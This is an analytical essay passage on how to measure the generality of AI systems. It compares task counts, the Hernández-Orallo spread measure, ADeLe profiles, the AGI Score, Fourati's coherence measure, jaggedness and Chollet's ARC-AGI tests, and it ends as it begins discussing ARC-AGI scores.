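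The Commission may take benchmarks into account in future. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, proposes measuring capability in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, describes how to combine the results into a single score for generality. This score would be closer to the Act's definition than compute is, but someone would still have to choose the areas and decide what score is enough.

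### Two classes or five levels

Researchers have also sorted systems into classes of breadth without counting tasks one by one. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and uses two classes. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise and extend this work in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

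A separate scale rates performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a virtuoso narrow system. The scale separates capability from breadth, but sorting breadth into only two classes, narrow and general, misses gradual change. A narrow system could go from one task to a dozen related ones and still be classed as narrow.

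Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, plus a zero level for systems that can't do any task. They place four systems on the scale.

| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
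| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None of the four |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None of the four |

These levels separate AlphaGo from the car, which has to handle many parts of driving and navigation. The two language models are at the same level, even though Claude could use tools such as a web browser and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it higher on autonomy, effect on its surroundings and complexity of goals. The step from several domains to most of them is so large that systems could become broader for years without leaving G.3.

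Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign generality levels from short descriptions, without a list of domains or a pass mark, so two assessors might disagree. They treat driving as one domain, but someone who counted recognising objects, predicting what pedestrians will do and planning a route as separate domains could put a self-driving car at G.3.

### How finely to divide the work

Every count of tasks depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose a program translates between any two of 20 languages, in both directions. It does one task if the list has a single entry for translation, and 20 × 19 = 380 tasks if each direction of each language pair has its own entry.

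Suppose also that a chatbot can translate between only five of the 20 languages, but still passes all 30 tasks on the list with a single entry for translation. On the finer list, it passes the 29 non-translation tasks and 5 × 4 = 20 translation tasks.

| System | Translation as one task | Each direction of each pair as a task |
|---|---|---|
| Translation program | 1 | 380 |
| Chatbot | 30 | 49 |

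The choice of list determines which system counts as more general, and it also affects trends. If the program's developers add ten languages, its count rises from 380 to 870 on the finer list but stays at 1 on the coarser list. Under Moës's temporary definition, a program that translated between four languages could count as general-purpose on the finer list, because it would do 12 tasks.

Both lists are reasonable. A firm that needs Polish translated to Danish can't use a program that only translates French to Spanish, yet most people would say a Polish-to-Danish program does the same kind of work. Uuk and colleagues recommend that tasks overlap as little as possible and be neither too specific nor too abstract. They point out that O\*NET lists "recommending" economic policies separately from "advising" on them. Following their advice would remove duplicates like that, but we would still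 have to decide whether to count language pairs separately.

Some comparisons hold however we divide the work into tasks. If a later system can do everything an earlier one could, and more, its range has widened. Its count should be at least as high on any sensible list, although how much higher depends on the list. In the example, the program handles 360 translation tasks that the chatbot can't, and the chatbot does 29 other tasks that the program can't, so neither system's range contains the other's.

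El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that counting uses instead of tasks leads to the same difficulty. They imagine a social media company that uses a language model to translate messages. We could describe this use as social media, translation or predicting the next token. If social media counts as a use, the model looks very general, but basic software for encrypting data or preparing it for transmission would look more general still, because it is used in even more activities. If we describe each use as predicting the next token, the model has only one use.

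Revenue at least has a standard unit, but a system can earn a great deal by doing one valuable thing for many customers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a leaked document in which, they say, OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as general if it earned hundreds of billions of dollars. They object that the investment company BlackRock's Aladdin system, and probably Google's AdSense, would then be more general than any language model. Their figure for Aladdin, $21.6 trillion, is the value of the assets it managed in 2020, not its revenue. AdSense is a better example because Google earned about $238 billion from advertising in 2023, though AdSense is only one part of that business.

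El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the functions a system's programming interface offers outside users, though they admit this is not fully rigorous and that some functions are more general than others. A calculator with separate functions for 50 operations would score 50, while an LLM with one function that accepts any text would score 1. They also say that a system is general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. That would rank the LLM higher, but we would again have to decide what counts as one task.

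### Averaging over tasks

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that researchers judge AI models by how well they perform across many tasks instead of trying to measure their intelligence. It compares models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their results on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not always do better on LMArena.

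One paper identifies three assumptions behind attempts to measure intelligence. Generality is the assumption that a good system performs well across a broad range of tasks. Stability is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will remain a good test. Realism is the assumption that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results. The paper argues that evaluation needs only the assumption of generality.

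Their definition starts with a set of tasks and gives each task *t* a weight *Q*(*t*), its probability of being drawn at random. A model's generality is its expected score on a task drawn this way. For a finite list, this is the sum of *Q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*) over all the tasks, where *f*(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. The definition doesn't need a pass mark, so a rise from 69% to 71% on one task changes the model's generality only slightly.

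A thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo is meant to show that generality doesn't depend on the other assumptions. The first engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that fits all three sports. The third optimises average performance across the three sports and succeeds. But the third engineer's robot is ready for polo only because polo was in the set of tasks. If someone then asked it to swim, the third engineer would have the same problem as the first.

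Their statistical argument is that testing a model on *n* independently chosen tasks makes the error in its estimated average about √*n* times smaller than testing it on one. If scores typically vary between tasks by 0.3, the error is about 0.3 with one task and 0.03 with 100. This is a good reason to test many tasks, but their final formula goes too far. It implies that enough questions on just two tasks would remove nearly all the error, which contradicts an earlier step in their proof, where one error term shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. The argument also requires independent tasks, but a program that translates well from Polish to Danish probably translates well from Danish to Polish too. Splitting translation into 380 tasks therefore adds much less information than adding 379 unrelated tasks.

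We can test whether the definition solves the granularity problem by applying it to the translation program and the chatbot, with equal weights for all tasks and a score of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. The program scores 0.03 and the chatbot 1 on the list of 30 tasks, but the program scores 0.93 and the chatbot 0.12 on the finer list of 409. The ranking reverses, as it did with the counts.

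Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide important differences, such as whether a system fails only on hard tasks or only on easy ones. They therefore add task difficulty to the measure, and they claim that relabelling the tasks doesn't change the result. Renaming a task wouldn't change it, but splitting the task into 380 tasks might. Their formula still averages scores at each level of difficulty using the weights *Q*, so the same reversal could happen among tasks of equal difficulty.

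The definition does help if we choose the weights before dividing the tasks. Suppose translation has a weight of 1/30 however many language pairs we list. The program then scores 0.03 on both lists, and the chatbot scores 1 on the shorter list and 0.97 on the finer one, which includes languages it can't translate. But Dhar and colleagues don't say how to choose the weights. They ask only for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, without saying what the sample should represent.

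One way to weight tasks is by the share of working time that people spend on each kind. A researcher studying a trend would have to keep these weights fixed. Otherwise, a model's score could rise just because people were spending more time on the tasks it did well. Even with fixed weights, a model could get a high average by doing well on a narrow range of tasks. If programming had a weight of 0.6, a model that could only write programs could score 0.6, while a model that got half marks on every task would score 0.5.

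## Measuring how evenly a system performs

A system's average score can hide how narrow it is. Measuring how much its scores vary from task to task can also mislead, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show with a small example.

Suppose two agents, which can be any person, animal or program, take a test of six tasks with four questions each. Both get 15 of the 24 questions right, for a mean score of 0.625. The first agent scores 0.5 on three tasks and 0.75 on the other three, which gives a variance of 0.016. The second gets full marks on three tasks, 0.75 on one and nothing on the other two, which gives a variance of 0.203. If low variance meant generality, the first agent would be more general, because it can do part of every task.

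That conclusion looks wrong once we know how hard the questions are. The second agent reliably answers easy questions, and its success rate falls sharply as questions get harder. The first agent is about as inconsistent on easy questions as on hard ones. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort the same questions into four subjects, the first agent fails every question in one subject, including the easy ones.

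The variance also depends on how we group the questions. If we treat each of the 24 questions as a separate task, both agents have the same variance, about 0.23. And comparing variances assumes that a score of 0.75 means the same thing on every task, which is rarely true of real tests.

### Capability and generality as separate numbers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore start from difficulty. They give every task a difficulty *h* and plot the agent's average success at each difficulty, *ψ*(*h*), which runs from 0 to 1. They call this plot the agent characteristic curve. Capability, *Ψ*, is the area under it:

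*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

The integral runs over all difficulties from zero upwards. A second integral gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

*M* = ∫ *h* · *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Dividing *M* by *Ψ* gives the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves. If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, this average is exactly half its capability. Spread, *S*, measures how far an agent is from that pattern, and generality, *Γ*, is the reciprocal of spread:

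*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

*Γ* = 1/*S*

Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder. Its capability is 5 and its *M* is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 and none harder. Its capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the first agent's, but its *M* is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The table adds three more invented agents.

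| What the agent solves | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| A share that falls steadily from all at 0 to none at 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing below 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Everything up to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite |

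The last agent is very weak, yet it is fully general because it has no gaps below its limit.

Measured generality can also fall when a system improves. Suppose the agent that solves everything up to 5 learns to solve half of the tasks between 5 and 10 and forgets nothing. Its capability rises to 7.5, but its spread rises from 0 to 2.5, so its generality falls from infinity to 0.4. The agent would be more general than before by a count of tasks, but it is less general by the 2021 measure because some tasks it fails are now easier than some it can do.

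The measure reflects how well a task's difficulty predicts whether a system will solve it. If a fully general agent solves a task, it will also solve any easier one, so a user who knows how hard a job is can tell whether to hand it over. Knowing the difficulty doesn't help with the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty, because it is as likely to fail a task of difficulty 1 as one of difficulty 9.

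Generality in this sense also applies only to the tasks in the test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the measure on programs in computer chess championships, with each opponent's final score as the difficulty. A program that beat every weaker opponent and lost to every stronger one would be fully general by this measure, even if it could only play chess. A high value can indicate breadth only if the test covers a broad set of tasks.

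### Evidence that the two come apart

One of their tests asked 48 people and 12 programs to complete series of letters. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions and had high capability, between 11 and 12 on the test's difficulty scale. But they were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series that followed this kind of pattern and missed simple series that followed others.

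To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of generality. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. In nine of the 13 sets of results they summarise, its correlation with capability was between −0.2 and 0.2, so an agent's capability was little help in predicting its generality. The largest correlation, 0.92, came from an experiment in which people, monkeys and neural networks recognised distorted pictures, and the researchers suspect that the experiment's design produced it.

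All of these results depend on how we measure difficulty. In one analysis, 419 programs sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first rated each flower's difficulty by how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On this scale, a type of decision tree was the most general program and a neural network the most capable. They then rated difficulty by how many yes-or-no steps another decision tree needed to classify the flower. On that scale, a support vector machine was the most general and a linear discriminant the most capable (both are older statistical methods). The correlation between generality and capability rose from −0.32 to 0.11.

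Stretching a difficulty scale matters less than reordering the tasks on it. If we replaced each difficulty *h* in the table with *h*²/10, the agent that solves everything up to 5 would solve everything up to 2.5 and still be fully general. But its capability would fall from 5 to 2.5, while the agent that solves half of everything up to 10 would stay at 5, so the two would no longer be equally capable. If we instead changed which tasks counted as hard, the first agent might fail some tasks below its limit and no longer be fully general.

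### Rating questions on 18 demands

A single difficulty scale works well for letter series, but a question in chemistry and a question about what someone else believes can be hard for different reasons. ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, rates each question separately on each kind of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, published the method in *Nature* in 2026.

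The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), lists 16,108 questions in 63 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks. (Its table adds up to 16,308 because one subtotal is 200 too high.) The project rates the questions on 18 demands. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, verbal expression and working out what other people think. Five concern knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it.

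Written instructions describe each level from 0 to 5. For spatial reasoning, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, and predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3. Writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device can be level 5. An LLM rated the questions, and the researchers checked a subset of its ratings against human ratings.

To find a model's level on one demand, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of that demand, as in an agent characteristic curve. They leave out questions that require a higher level of another demand. If a question needs level 3 logic and level 5 chemistry, the model may get it wrong only because it doesn't know the chemistry. They then fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the results, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Its ability profile is the set of these levels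 for all 18 demands.

Suppose a model's curve for logical reasoning gives success rates of 95% at level 2, 73% at level 3, 27% at level 4 and 5% at level 5. The curve crosses 50% at level 3.5, so the model's ability is 3.5. A second model could have the same ability but a much flatter curve, with success rates of 68% at level 2 and 32% at level 5. A user would be safer giving easy logic questions to the first model, but the profile doesn't show this because it records only the halfway point. It leaves out the steepness of the curve, which the 2021 measure was designed to capture.

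ADeLe helps with the problem of how finely to divide tasks. About a third of its questions come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which would make up about a third of a plain average score. But ADeLe's ability levels depend on success rates at each level of demand, so adding thousands of similar questions would make the estimates more precise without giving that benchmark more weight. The researchers still had to choose which demands to measure.

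The profile has no overall score for generality. We can call a later model more general than an earlier one if its level is at least as high on every demand and higher on some. If its knowledge improves while its attention gets worse, the profile shows both changes but not which matters more.

### Trends in the profiles of 21 models

An analysis published online in August 2026 used the ADeLe profiles of 21 LLMs to look for trends. It combined the 18 demands into ten groups and plotted each group's scores against the models' release dates. For each group, it fitted a straight line through the frontier models, those that scored at least as high as every earlier model.

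The best scores rose in all ten groups, with no sign of levelling off, and a straight line fitted the trend well except perhaps for attention. By 2025 they were above level 5 in every group. On the scale for time demand, each level represents tasks that take about ten times as long as those one level below, and level 5 means at least 16 hours of work for a competent person.

The analysis also compared the models with pupils aged 13 and 14, using 183 questions from an international school test. This comparison was possible for seven of the ten groups. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best LLMs reached the level of pupils in about the top fifth on all seven.

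These results are good evidence that progress was not confined to one or two abilities. But because of how the analysis chose frontier models, their scores can never fall over time, so the informative result is how fast each line rose. The frontier can also consist of different models in different groups. One developer's model might have set the record for reasoning and another's for social understanding, so every line could rise even if no single model had improved on everything.

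The data have other limits:

- The questions are text only, and the models could not use tools, so the profiles leave out images, sound and work with software.
- There are no Claude models among the 21, although Claude is one of the leading families.
- No question has a rating above 5, so a score above 5 is an extrapolation from how reliably a model answers questions below its limit.

Another problem affects uneven models in particular. Suppose a question needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 biology, and a model has ability 6 in mathematics and 1 in biology. The model will probably fail because its biology is too weak. But ADeLe counts the question towards mathematics, where the demand is highest, and leaves it out when estimating biology ability. The failure lowers the model's mathematics score, so its profile may look more even than it is.

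The evidence is "mild", according to the analysis itself. Its argument is that even if LLMs remain uneven, their weakest abilities are on course to surpass those of the best people. This projection extends straight lines well beyond the hardest questions in the data, and it doesn't cover abilities that text questions can't test.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with people more directly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its test on Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

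Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%. They divide each ability into smaller parts with fixed marks. Reasoning, for example, has four marks for finding rules, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. The marks add up to an AGI Score from 0% to 100%.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
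|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three. Much of the gain came from reasoning and from images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't process at all. Neither model got any marks for storing long-term memories. In a typical test of this, the system has to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the name of someone it "met" yesterday. Both models also scored zero out of four for avoiding false statements when retrieving knowledge.

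The list of abilities is fixed in advance, so a developer cannot choose only the tests its system passes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength of the approach, but points out that breadth here means covering the ten domains, which is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions. A system could score high without being good at learning new tasks.

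Even with equal weights, the score depends on what counts as one ability. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. If we averaged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-4 would score 29% and GPT-5 would score 65%. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory domains, such as smell, touch and movement, from a list of 16 in the psychological literature, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. If we included all six and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would be 36%.

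A test made for people may also measure something different in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests. The ranking did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two were inversely related. Those tests covered more than cognitive ability, so this doesn't show that the AGI Score is wrong, but it does mean that anyone using the score to predict how a model will perform at work has to check the prediction separately.

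We found no published AGI Scores for models released after GPT-5. The website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on August 19, 2026, though anyone can apply the tests by hand.

ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, saw a 50% chance of a model scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. It also reports that the researchers thought only long-term memory storage needed a research breakthrough and expected ordinary engineering to fix the other gaps.

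### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90% on a plain average. Khoja's 95% threshold would exclude it, because a system can reach 95% only if it scores at least 5 out of 10 on every ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a weak ability can hold back the others. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* reports that they compare this to a car engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness by working around it. A chatbot that searches the web will make fewer false statements even if the underlying model is no better at retrieving what it learned, and a very long input can stand in for memory, though processing it takes a lot of computation. Such a workaround may be good enough for a customer, but it misleads anyone trying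 to find out whether the model has the ability.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the scoring rule should reflect the engine comparison. Fourati uses a family of averages that raise each score to the power *p*, take the mean, and then take the *p*th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to weak abilities. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (for ten scores, the tenth root of their product), and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

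On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (Fourati used an earlier version of the GPT-5 results, with a total one point higher.) Both models look much further from AGI, but the relative improvement looks larger, since GPT-5's score is 3.4 times GPT-4's on Fourati's measure and 2.1 times on the ordinary average.

Fourati's main argument is plausible, since a worker who forgot everything overnight would be hard to employ even if they were good at algebra. But the exact figures depend on which number replaces a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001, on a scale where full marks are 1. With this replacement, we get a geometric mean of 15% for the final GPT-5 scores, but if we use 0.01 instead, we get 39% for the same scores.

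The measure also rises sharply with the first progress on a missing ability. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be 60%, only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. That jump could be right if poor memory was limiting all the other abilities, but otherwise it would greatly exaggerate the change.

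As support, Fourati points to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-5's 24% is closer to those results than its ordinary average of 58% is. GPT-4's 7% was similarly close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and scores on an easier benchmark would have been closer to the ordinary average.

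### Jaggedness

A system's ability profile is jagged when the system does well on some tasks but fails at others that look no harder. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as jagged because they perform at an expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The paper proposes that developers measure and publish this jaggedness because it affects how safely people can use a model.

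Jaggedness can also occur within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then confidently answer a similar-looking one wrong. A change in wording or formatting may be enough to cause this. The paper also cites a field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that seemed similar. A profile with one score per ability would average over such failures, so a user couldn't tell from a score of 7 out of 10 which questions the model will answer correctly.

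Researchers also use "jaggedness" for other things. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several, including accuracy that collapses once a problem passes a certain complexity, and answers that get worse when a model reasons for longer. Such a collapse isn't necessarily unevenness in the sense of the 2021 measure, because a model that solved everything below that complexity and nothing above it would count as fully general.

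Models with the same overall score can be uneven in different ways. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, found that models with similar overall scores had visibly different profiles across its seven categories. A Stanford report quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable" in performance, but someone choosing between them for a particular job would still need their profiles.

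A model can improve at everything and still become more jagged. Suppose a system and its successor get these scores, in per cent.

| Ability | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 50 | 85 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 90 |
| Interpreting images | 30 | 45 |
| Remembering past conversations | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 32.5 | 60 |
| Gap between best and worst | 40 | 70 |

Every ability has improved, and the weakest ability's score has doubled. The gap between the best and worst scores has widened from 40 points to 70, but the ratio of best to worst has fallen slightly, from 5 to 4.5. So we could describe AI as becoming either more or less jagged, depending on whether we use the difference or the ratio.

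The measures disagree in the same way on the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table shows the results for several measures, calculated from the marks out of 10 for each ability.

| Measure | More general if | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Verdict on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | It rises | 27% | 57% | More general |
| Fourati's measure | It rises | 7% | 24% | More general |
| Abilities with at least half marks | It rises | 2 | 5 | More general |
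| Lowest ability | It rises | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Gap between best and worst | It falls | 8 | 10 | Less general |
| Standard deviation | It falls | 2.7 | 3.1 | Less general |
| Standard deviation divided by average | It falls | 1.0 | 0.55 | More general |

For most purposes, the first three rows are better evidence of breadth than the gap or the standard deviation. A system that scored zero on every ability would have no gap, but it would not be general. The lowest ability matters most to someone who needs a system to do a whole job without help, because one missing ability can keep the system from finishing.

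The 2021 measure isn't in the table because it requires a common difficulty scale, which the AGI Score lacks. GPT-5 would count as more general on that measure if the tasks it still failed were more concentrated among the hardest ones. A comparison using ADeLe would require both models' levels on all 18 demands, and would clearly favour GPT-5 only if its level was no lower than the earlier model's on any of them.

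Any comparison of easy and hard tasks must also specify who finds them easy. Most people can remember a conversation from yesterday but can't solve calculus problems quickly, and GPT-5 looks uneven to us because its strengths are the reverse. If we rated difficulty by how often LLMs failed, remembering the conversation would count as very hard, so GPT-5's results would look much more even and people's would look uneven.

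Comparing AI with people is still useful for learning which human work it can do. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another framework of this kind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and invited outside developers to compete to build the tests it needs, so at that stage the framework was a plan for measuring progress and had no trend to report.

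On the AGI Score, GPT-5 already gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and none for storing memories, so the gap between its best and worst scores can't widen. If a later model gets even one mark for memory, the gap will shrink.

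## Testing whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks

Task counts and ability profiles both score what a system can already do. A developer who knows what is on the list can collect training data for each item, and the score will rise even if the system is no better at learning than its predecessor. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so we should judge it by how efficiently it acquires new skills.

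We rarely need to distinguish skill from the ability to learn in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. But a chess program may play well only because engineers worked out how to play and wrote that into its code. In that case, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers.

### Skill and what it took to get it

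Chollet's definition sets a system's skill against four other things. Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, including any knowledge its designers built in. Experience is the data or practice it then learns from. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what that experience covered. Leaving out some weights, each task in the scope contributes

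(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game, and both end up winning 80% of their games. Each starts with 10 units of prior information, but the first needs 990 units of practice and the second only 90. If the generalisation difficulty is the same, we divide by the sum of prior information and practice, which is 1,000 for the first program and 100 for the second. The second therefore scores ten times as high, though the two would be equal on a count of tasks learned.

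The units come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No procedure can find that length in every case, so researchers can't calculate the score exactly for a real model and have to rely on tests that limit how much priors and experience can help.

Chollet also sorts systems by how much novelty they can cope with. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, as an image classifier does with photographs of cats and dogs it hasn't seen before. The bank's fraud detector does the same with new payments. Broad generalisation means coping with situations the designers didn't foresee, across a whole category of related tasks. Chollet's examples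 are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, could do this. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks, which is much stricter than using it for the range of tasks a system can do.

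A task may be new to a system but familiar to its developer, who can prepare the system for it. Chollet therefore wants test tasks that neither has seen. He criticises benchmarks such as GLUE, a collection of language tasks, because developers know all the tasks in advance. Adding more such tasks would test more skills but, in his view, still not generality.

### Piecemeal training and the range users see

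The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes how this works for LLMs in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Early LLMs became much more general than previous systems because they learned from the public web, which covers so many subjects. Once developers had used nearly all of it, further progress took more work. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, they may have to find or generate data on that subject, remove poor and duplicate text, and paraphrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

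People read far less text and practise far less than models do, yet Ng thinks people can generalise to a far wider range of tasks. If he is right about how models improve, they can do more tasks partly because many separate projects have each added one skill. He accepts that models also generalise to a limited degree, and he expects rapid progress either way.

One reply is that users care about which tasks a system can do, however it learned them. A hotel manager who needs a letter translated into Polish doesn't benefit from knowing how many Polish sentences the model read in training. The developer pays for training once, and then millions of people can use the result. On this view, a model that learned a thousand tasks one by one is still more general than a model that learned ten very efficiently.

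This reply is right about the claim that AI systems can now do a wider range of tasks, because a system can still do those tasks even if developers trained it specifically for them. Chollet partly agrees, since he says that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is the whole goal. But users also bring tasks that nobody trained the model for, such as filling in a form that only one company uses. If developers trained a model for the tasks on a published list, its results on that list will overstate how well it does on unfamiliar tasks. Tests with unfamiliar tasks can measure the difference.

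### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each puzzle consists of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The system typically gets two to six pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. It then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

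In a puzzle of this kind, the first pair might show a red square near the top of an empty grid and then the same square in the bottom row. In the second pair, a blue square moves down until it rests on a grey block. The rule is that coloured squares fall until something stops them. The new grid might have green and yellow squares at several heights above grey blocks, and the system has to draw the grid after the coloured squares have fallen. The next puzzle has a different rule, so learning this one doesn't help directly. The puzzles don't require schooling, because Chollet tried to use only ideas that people have from very early in life.

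ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces them with simple turn-based games. The system isn't given instructions or told the goal, so it has to try things, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and then plan its moves.

The scoring is different too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a system's score on each level is

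(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%, even though it finished the level. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed or that it succeeded slowly, so we can't compare percentages on ARC-AGI-3 with those on the grid puzzles.

The score also depends on which humans set the baseline. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player takes 10 actions, the median player 15 and the AI 30, the AI scores 11% against the second-best player and 25% against the median player.

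ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but we would expect some gap because the scoring formula penalises every wasted move.

### Scores and the harness dispute

In May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

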